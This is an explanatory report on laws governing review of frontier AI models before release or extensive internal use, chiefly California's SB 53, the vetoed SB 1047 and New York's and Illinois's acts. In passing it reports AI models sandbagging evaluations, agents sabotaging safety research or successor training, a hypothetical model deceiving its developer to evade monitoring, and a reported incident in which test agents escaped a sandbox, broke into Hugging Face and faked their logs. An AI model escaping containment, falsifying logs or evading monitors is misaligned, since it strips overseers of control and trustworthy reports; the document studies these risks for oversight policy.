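# Legal review of frontier AI models before release or extensive internal use

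## What is reviewed, and why before internal use

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models decide separately whether their own staff may use each new model widely and whether customers may use it. The decision about staff usually comes weeks or months earlier. Since 2025 a few laws have imposed duties on companies making either decision. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish how they check their risk assessments and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". New York has adopted nearly the same wording, and a European Union code of practice requires companies to justify the remaining risks in writing. The review is this check of risk assessments and safeguards. It takes place after testing and before the decision, and it covers whether the tests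 support the company's conclusions and whether the safeguards are enough.

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the initial training run and later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that builds such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Computation is a rough measure of danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), an earlier expert study commissioned by California's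 governor, accepted such thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary" and advised the state to keep revising them.

### From threshold to decision

Some AI models are unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic trained one, Claude Mythos Preview, and began using it internally in February 2026.

The company should have decided beforehand what level of model capability would require special handling. This capability threshold is separate from the 10²⁶ compute threshold, which determines only whether the law applies. For cyberattacks, a company might set the capability threshold at the point where a model could break into a well-defended network with little human help. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes that includes cyberattacks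 by an AI system without meaningful human oversight.

The assessment then estimates whether the model has reached that level. Testers give it practice networks and real programs to attack, and compare its results with those of models already on the market. A poor score proves little, because the model may have refused the task. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies and regulators, adds that better tools or further training may raise the model's abilities later, and that the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a way that hides what it can do.

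Mitigations are safeguards that lower the risk. To reduce the risk from customer use, the company can train the model to refuse requests for attack code, filter its output, and sell access only to vetted buyers. Most of these do little against a risk that starts inside the company. The useful safeguards against internal risks are limits on which employees may use the model, logs of what it does, monitoring software that can stop an action before it takes effect, and barriers between the model and the systems that hold its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

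Mitigations are adequate if they lower the assessed risk enough for the use under decision. Adequacy is the hardest link to establish because nobody has a number for "enough". Delaney and colleagues propose that the company write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is acceptably safe. The safety case has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available systems already pose. To do this, the company examines whether the model, or an employee misusing it, has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. The hacking model plainly has the means, so its safety case must rely on motive and opportunity, using tests of how the model behaves when it seems to be unwatched and evidence that the monitoring would catch it. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to be the first to fail as models improve.

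Comparing a model with what is already public means that each release raises the baseline, so a risk that would have failed the test one year can pass it the next without having become smaller. More generally, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may therefore create a false sense of safety.

Some of the work of checking such an argument is tedious but important. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated AI research and found that the summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also found that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

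The decision comes last, and it has more than two possible outcomes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal, matched deployment to assessed risk. Under that proposal, a model with no severe risk needs no extra limits, a model with some dangerous uses and some safe ones needs strong guardrails, and a model whose severe risks nobody can mitigate with enough confidence should stay undeployed. In practice, companies also release models in stages or to selected users. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026, and in April the company gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners but held it back from general sale. The same test results can therefore lead to different decisions for different users, so a model found adequate for one use still has to be assessed for another.

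### Use inside the company

Six weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch in 2023. Outsiders do not know the interval for most recent models.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how a model used inside its developer differs from the product customers later see. Customers reach the model through a metered interface with filters and usage limits. Employees may have a helpful-only version that can read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Users, researchers and journalists report on a public release, but outsiders learn about internal use only if the company chooses to tell them. A model that can hack also poses a different hazard inside the company, where an engineer's copy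 may refuse nothing and run on the network that stores its weights. The customer's copy refuses to write attacks and runs far from sensitive systems.

The amount of work models do in this position grew fast during 2026. In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) and how it divides its computing power. Claude led about 26% of the measured research work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of it ran without people. Anthropic based these figures on a sample of some 15,000 tasks from its internal records,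 but it had Claude study how each kind of task was done and a separate Claude model assign the grades, so the 26% is better evidence of a steep rise than of an exact level.

Software already does most of the day-to-day supervision of internal AI use at Anthropic. According to figures from the same exercise, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and monitoring software blocked about 0.002% of them, or some twenty thousand actions. Other software flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about fifty of those went to a person.

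Other companies report similar trends using different measures. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The figures OpenAI released in November were more mixed. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put the share of its new code that AI generates, and engineers then approve, at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous fall, though such shares give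 little indication of who chose the work or how hard it was.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose researchers spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR believed much of the gain came from AI itself.

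### The risks in view

Three risks recur in arguments for reviewing internal use. The most familiar is theft. Someone who copies a model's weights can train away its safeguards and run it unmonitored. Delaney and colleagues think an outside hacker would find an internal model no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. The added danger comes from employees with privileged access, the possibility that the model copies itself outside the company, and the model's greater value to a thief, since the internal model is usually the company's most capable.

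The model may also act outside its developer's control. An agent that writes research code could weaken safety experiments or slip bad data into its successor's training, and the damage could build up over several generations of models before anyone noticed. People disagree about how likely this is, but the safeguards against it are imperfect. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

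Another concern is that AI research could speed up where nobody outside the company can see it. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of release because a company's choices about its internal models shape which products exist later, and how soon. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may grow reluctant to release models that speed up research, because rivals would benefit, and this would widen the gap between internal and public models. Some of the concern comes from the laboratories themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning a process in which AI systems build their own successors with no person in charge.

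### Objections to regulating internal use

Product law normally applies from the point of sale, because no customer is exposed before then. The EU's AI Act partly follows this logic. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This logic holds for harms that reach people through the product, such as bad advice to a user, but not for the risks above. Stolen weights or an attack launched from a company's own network can hurt people who never bought anything, and a corrupted successor model is already damaged when it reaches customers.

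Companies also worry about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of how a developer divides its computing power, or where in training it uses its models, would help competitors, and that news of a large shift toward internal use could push rivals to hurry. Details of the monitoring could help a malicious employee or a misaligned model evade it. They propose publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive material to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality. They concede that a regulator might still dislike what it sees.

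These are mostly objections to disclosure, and a company can review a model thoroughly without publishing anything. But secrecy limits what outsiders can confirm. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Readers could see METR's conclusions about risk but had to take much of the basis for them on trust.

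The strongest objection to the review itself is that it would burden research. Internal models change constantly, as engineers fine-tune them, connect them to new tools and split off variants. Fully reviewing every change would halt the work, but a single review at the start would soon be out of date. Demanding tests of agents are also expensive and hard to run reliably. Delay can harm safety too, since, as OpenAI points out, an automated researcher can also work on alignment and defenses. Delaney and colleagues propose requiring a new safety case only when an internal system is riskier than anything the company has released and the old safety case no longer covers it. A bug fix or one added tool would not require a new case, and a quarterly report would catch small changes that add up. This seems a workable compromise, though it leaves the company to judge when the risk has risen, and SB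 53 gives little guidance because it never defines "extensively".

### Four legal designs

A law can let the company choose its review method, as SB 53 does, but require it to describe the review in a published framework and follow that framework. It can prescribe the review, as the European code does when it names the risks that signatories must assess and recommends giving those who test a model before release at least twenty business days of access. It can require an outside audit, as an earlier version of SB 53 would have done for some systems before legislators removed that requirement. Or it can require government approval before the company goes ahead, as the United States does for new medicines.

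The designs can overlap, since the European code also calls for independent evaluators. Any of them can fail to cover internal use if its duties begin at release. Kwon and Casper found this gap in a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have let regulators request a model's code and weights but gave them no means of enforcement against a system the company never released.

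## California's SB 53: the review clause and what enforces it

SB 53's review requirement is a single line, the fourth of ten topics that a large frontier developer must cover in its published framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, as a stricter version of SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, turned SB 53 into a transparency bill in July 2025. In his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the "trust, but verify" approach of the expert report that Newsom had commissioned after the veto.

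### The wording of the clause

Section 22757.12(a)(4) of the enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations". This review takes place "as part of the decision" to "deploy" a model or "use it extensively internally".

"Reviewing assessments" implies that the developer has already done assessments. Two items earlier, the law requires the developer to describe its capability thresholds and how it tests whether a model has crossed them. Reviewing that work means checking it before relying on it, for instance by asking whether the testers brought out everything the model could do. The clause does not require the reviewer to be independent of the testers or to repeat any test.

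SB 53 does not define "adequacy of mitigations". The closest standard is its definition of catastrophic risk, since that is the risk mitigations have to address. The definition covers a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, so harm from stolen weights or from the company's own agents counts. When comparing a model with what is already public, a developer may disregard information that people can get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". This allows a developer to disregard a recipe found in a library book, but not one available only from a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion is limited to information, so it does not cover a model's ability to carry out an attack by itself.

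The words "as part of the decision" mean that the review must come before launch. But they give it a limited role, since executives can read the review, agree that the safeguards are weak and still go ahead for other reasons.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, change or copy a model, or build it into other software. Releasing a model to a few selected customers therefore counts as deployment. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so giving an outside evaluator access for testing does not count. The law includes affiliates' revenue in a developer's total, but does not specify whether an affiliate that uses the model is a third party.

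"Use it extensively internally" is the vaguest phrase. Extensive use could plausibly be measured by headcount, computing time, access to sensitive systems or share of research work, and these measures can give different answers. Ten engineers who run a model day and night across the company's whole codebase are using it extensively by most of these measures, but not by headcount. Testing is a harder case, because a developer could reasonably decide that an evaluation is not extensive use, yet evaluations can do damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

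### A duty to describe, then a duty to comply

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing its approach to the ten topics, but it does not directly require the company to review a model. The duty to review a particular model comes from the company's own framework. A company breaks the law if it commits in its framework to having a safety committee examine every model before most employees can use it, and then skips that step. It could instead commit only to a short discussion among executives, and holding that discussion would be enough to comply.

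According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. Taken literally, "whether" would let a company comply by admitting that it does no review. The enacted text looks slightly stricter because it requires the developer to describe how it approaches reviewing, and a company that does no review has no approach to describe. The attorney general could argue that a framework that admits to no review is not the "compliant document" the law demands. It would be much harder to challenge a framework that describes a real but weak review.

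In their October 2025 explainer, Singer and Phillips-Robins read the clause as requiring more than its text does. They wrote that before a company deploys a model or uses it extensively, the framework must explain what assessments and mitigations are in place and why the company believes they are adequate. Under the statute, the framework must describe a way of judging adequacy, but no provision requires the company to publish its judgment of a given model or its reasons. One framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, and the developer has to revisit it once a year, whatever decisions it makes in between. The transparency report does cover a single model, but the company must publish it only at deployment.

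A defender of the stronger reading could cite section 5 of the act, which directs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. That might persuade a court to reject a framework too vague to describe anything. But a court would have to go much further to read a duty to describe a procedure as a duty to justify every model in writing. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe what a conscientious company would do, and any company that promises this in its framework must do it.

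The developer therefore decides most of the details of a review. Its framework can define "extensively" and "adequate" loosely or leave them undefined. The framework must cover internal governance, so it should indicate who is responsible, but the final decision may belong to the board, the chief executive or the team that built the model. The developer does not have to keep a written record of the review. The only retention rule in this part of the law requires developers to keep, for five years, any passages they redact from their published documents.

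A bad result does not bar the company from using or releasing the model unless its framework says so. Even then, the company can change the framework. It must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days of a material change, but SB 53 does not settle which version binds it in the meantime. A company could in principle loosen its test, release the model the same week, and explain the change a few weeks later. The explanation would still be public, and the timing would be hard to defend.

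### The duties around the clause

Several other provisions affect the same decisions. The closest is item (10) of the list, which covers how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the mechanisms meant to oversee it. Item (10) does not include the word "extensively", so it applies to a trial by a handful of engineers even if the trial is too small to require a review under item (4). It also applies after the developer has decided to allow use. Like the review, the obligation is indirect, because the company writes the method it must follow.

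A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. All frontier developers must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and any other steps they took to fulfill the framework. A company may put all this in a system card. Adequacy is not among the required contents, but if a developer's framework commits it to a review, that review is one of the other steps, and the report should at least disclose that it took place.

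Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing, a large frontier developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The legislature had earlier considered making this material public. In the version of the bill that Stanford Law School (2025) outlined in August 2025, the same subdivision dealt with "Internal use assessment publication". The Assembly amended the bill on September 5 (California Legislature floor analysis), and the enacted subdivision provides for a confidential summary instead. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes on September 13 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening of the bill as a whole to lobbying by the technology industry.

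The internal-use summaries are almost entirely confidential. They are exempt from public records requests, and within the emergency office only staff with a specific need to know may see them. SB 53 expressly allows the office and the attorney general to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that permission does not mention the summaries. The office's annual public report is only required to cover incidents. Legislators justified the secrecy on the grounds that releasing such information could threaten public safety, which is a fair concern about, for example, the weak points of a monitoring system. Arnold and Llerena object that internal-use assessments are among the likeliest sources of information relevant to national security, and are much less useful if a state agency keeps them secret.

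They also point to a perverse incentive in laws of this type. If a company has to report only on the assessments it makes, and no rule sets a minimum, it has a reason to make fewer or less thorough ones. Item (10) reduces the problem in California by requiring a company to carry out the assessments it promises in its framework, but the company still decides how much to promise.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone is not enough. This ban gives a review more legal weight than the review clause does. If a company tells the public that its safeguards are sufficient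 after its own reviewers concluded otherwise, the reviewers' memo is evidence against it. A company that wants to avoid creating such evidence might put fewer of its reviews in writing.

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to produce a required document. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales, and for the leading laboratories it is a negligible share. Multiple violations could raise the total, but SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. If staff use a model for sixteen weeks after the company skipped a promised review, that may be one violation, or more than a hundred if each day counts separately. The penalty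 section also does not provide for an order to stop using the model, so an attorney general who wanted one would have to rely on other law.

A skipped review can be punished only if someone notices it, and for internal use that person almost certainly works at the company. The law protects "covered employees", the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, who should include most people who carry out reviews. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that a catastrophic risk from its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Failing to follow the framework counts as a violation. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern,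 and brief their officers and directors every quarter. In a retaliation suit, once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without it.

These protections are strong but cover only a small group. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who uses the model every day and notices that nobody reviewed it may have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place.

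### A model in use from March and on sale from July

Suppose a large frontier developer opens a new model to most of its staff on March 10 and releases it to customers on July 1. The developer has promised in its framework to conduct a review before each step, and it sends internal-use summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. On April 20, the developer discovers that the model has deceived it to get around monitoring, seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident.

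| Date | What the company must do | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| By March 10 | Review assessments and mitigations for wide internal use, as its framework describes | Only the company |
| March 31 | Send a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk | A few state officials, in confidence |
| By May 5 | Report the April 20 incident, within 15 days of discovery | State officials; the public sees only anonymized totals the following year |
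| June 30 | Send the next summary | A few state officials, in confidence |
| By July 1 | Review again for release, and publish a transparency report | Everyone |

The public hears about the model 113 days after most of the staff began using it. The law does not require the company's transparency report to give the date of first internal use. It is less clear whether the report may also leave out the company's assessment of internal use. The report must summarize the assessments the company made under its framework, which on a literal reading include those of internal use. But the legislature created a confidential channel for such assessments, so a company could plausibly argue that the report need cover only the risks of release.

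Small changes to the facts shift the deadlines considerably. With a six-month schedule and a last summary on February 28, the next summary would be due at the end of August, two months after release. Until then, the state would know less about the model's internal use than customers knew about the product. If the company lets a bank run the model on the bank's own software from June 1, it has deployed the model on that date and owes the transparency report then instead of a month later. It doesn't owe a transparency report if it never releases the model.

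The July 1 review also cannot simply repeat the March review, because nearly four months of internal use should have produced evidence about how the model behaves. SB 53 does not require the company to use that evidence, but a review that ignored the April incident would be hard to call a review of adequacy.

### How SB 1047 would have handled the same decisions

SB 1047 would have put the duty in the statute. Its final text covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Section 22603 would have applied before a developer released such a model or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.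 It would also have had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not have used or released the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or enable such a harm.

In the example, these duties would have applied before March 10, probably some weeks earlier, when the first engineers used the model for real work. The number of users would not have mattered. The company would have had a record to show an auditor, and a bad enough result would have barred internal use as well as release.

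The bill still required judgment, because "unreasonable" is about as hard to measure as "adequate". The developer would have made the first judgment, but a court could later have found it wrong. Under SB 53, the main question for a court is instead whether the company did what it had promised.

Much of the opposition concerned other parts of the bill. Singer and Phillips-Robins list complaints about new liability for harms, a requirement that developers be able to shut models down, and rules that would have made cloud computing companies identify their customers. Eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to act against the bill and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was. SB 53 also has a compute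 threshold but requires much less of the companies above it.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. The bill's incident reporting and annual outside audits plausibly would have applied, and the audits might have exposed weak containment. It is doubtful that the rule on internal use would have applied, because the agents were undergoing an evaluation and the rule exempted reasonable evaluation. A court might have had to decide whether running that test in that sandbox was reasonable. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who had opposed the bill, did not regret his opposition and told the site that the federal government should regulate such matters.

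### Can the state check a review?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized SB 53 in November 2025 for its lack of verification. The criticism is hard to answer when applied to the review clause. An earlier draft required outside audits, but legislators removed them. The law now requires only that a company describe how it uses outside evaluators and, at deployment, disclose how far they were involved, and a company may report that they were not involved at all. The emergency office must review the incident reports that developers send it, but SB 53 does not require it to review internal-use summaries or give it the power to demand the full assessment behind one.

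SB 53 can be defended as a first stage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The report proposes trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

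Ziosi and colleagues concede that the "verify" half of the law's "trust but verify" motto is unfinished. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. The concession carries some weight because the report's lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the study that gave the law its motto. They also treat implementation choices, such as how detailed a framework has to be, as still open to the state. That choice matters more for the review clause than almost any other, because a framework that gives only generalities leaves nothing definite to enforce.

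The reply works better for released models than for internal ones. Once a model is on sale, researchers and customers can test it and compare the results with the transparency report, even without an inspector. During the sixteen weeks of internal use in the example, nobody outside the company has the model, and only a few state officials see the summaries. Verification then depends on employees who speak up and on the attorney general, who usually investigates after something has gone wrong.

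### The first year of enforcement

The state has been building its oversight capacity with the law already in force. In February 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta was setting up an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but his office was then occupied with a case about sexualized images from a chatbot, which had little to do with catastrophic risk. That month a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released a model. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that SB 53 required companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. By July the emergency office and the Department of Technology each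 had a science adviser on frontier AI safety, according to Friedrich's *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

There is little official guidance on internal use. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office, links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries and quotes the subdivision that requires the summaries. It gives no standard for what the summaries should contain and no advice on when internal use becomes extensive.

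The Hugging Face break-in was the first serious test of the law, and officials concluded that it did not trigger mandatory reporting. Jonathan Snow of the emergency office testified at an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that each element was arguable and the last was the hardest to meet. They noted that no outsider then knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Later in August, an outside investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This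 strengthens the case for deception but leaves open whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, went further, saying, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." That uncertainty is unsurprising because the law makes little of a review visible, and it applies equally to companies that review carefully and those that do no review. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was by then asking California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

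Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records. In mid-November he sued. The state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance and deception were grounds for a lawsuit in California long before SB 53, and SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws intact. A company that fully follows its framework can therefore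 still be sued over how it tested a model. Other developers may learn more about the safeguards they need during internal use from OpenAI's case than they have from the review clause.

For now, no agency has a clear mandate to specify what the clause requires. The emergency office can issue regulations only to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's. The Department of Technology must recommend updates by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That leaves the courts and the legislature to decide what "extensively" and "adequacy" mean. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that Wiener now supports amending his own law, and that in December Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, a bill to overhaul it.

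## New York and Illinois: registration and outside audits

New York and Illinois copied California's review clause word for word and, like California, leave "extensively" and "adequacy" undefined. They differ from California in the provisions around the clause. New York has set up an office that registers developers and can write rules, and Illinois will require an outside audit every year from 2028.

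### The same clause in three states

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, changes the opening words of the clause. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" a review, whereas California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" one. Kodama and Chen take this to mean that New York requires more detailed frameworks. A sentence promising that senior leaders consider safety before every launch might meet California's requirement, but it would be hard to defend as the detailed description New York requires.

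Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps California's looser wording. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who can replace the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries | The developer | The developer, if the state office agrees | The developer; unclear whether the agency must agree |
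| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York and Illinois also use California's definition of "deploy". Illinois slightly widens the exception for testing to include giving outsiders a model mainly so they can research it. New York's act is the only one of the three without whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that legislators removed them in an earlier amendment. The lack of these protections matters most for reviews of internal use, which outsiders rarely see.

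### The version New York passed in 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have regulated the decision to deploy a frontier model. It defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others, with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance, so a company's own use counted as deployment from the first real task, however few people were involved. The development exception covered only work on "the frontier model", while the evaluation exception also covered "other frontier models". On a close reading, an engineer who used a finished model to help build its successor was therefore deploying it.

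Before deploying a model, the developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not deploy the model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from serious crimes that a model carried out without meaningful human intervention. The attorney general could have sought a court order against the deployment and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

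Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but an amendment she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced its text with one modeled on California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as "largely intact" and points to the new revenue threshold and the much lower fines. That description is fair for the duties to publish documents. For decisions to use or release a model, the larger change is that the amendment removed the ban on deployment at unreasonable risk. It also removed the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, the provision for court orders, and the definition of "deploy" that covered internal use.

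The amendment also narrowed the definition of an incident. Under the 2025 bill, stolen weights or a model acting on its own initiative counted as an incident if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 might well have qualified under that definition. The amended definition is the same as California's, and California officials decided that the break-in did not meet it.

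The amended act, unlike the 2025 bill, requires regular reports on internal use and creates an office to read them. In exchange for giving up a rule that could have stopped a dangerous use, New York gets steadier information about uses in general.

### Registration and the state office

From January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. This applies even to a company that develops a model but never releases it. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The state office may add questions to the form, but the act does not require any information about a model's risks or whether the company has reviewed them. Registration is not a license, because the act gives the office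 no grounds for refusing a complete filing. A company that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day. Illinois has a nearly identical requirement that starts on the same day.

The New York office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services. Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on November 10 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

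DIGIT's most important power is to adopt regulations to implement the act. It may also consider new reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. California's emergency office has no general rulemaking power of this kind, and the Illinois act doesn't grant one. DIGIT could plausibly define "extensively", say how much detail a framework needs, or require companies to report the date and outcome of each review. Its authority would be weaker if it tried to set a level of risk that no model may exceed, since the legislature has just removed a rule of that kind. According to Spangler, Hochul said the state could also require a "kill switch". The authority for that is similarly doubtful, because a shutdown mechanism is a safeguard and the act's additional powers concern information.

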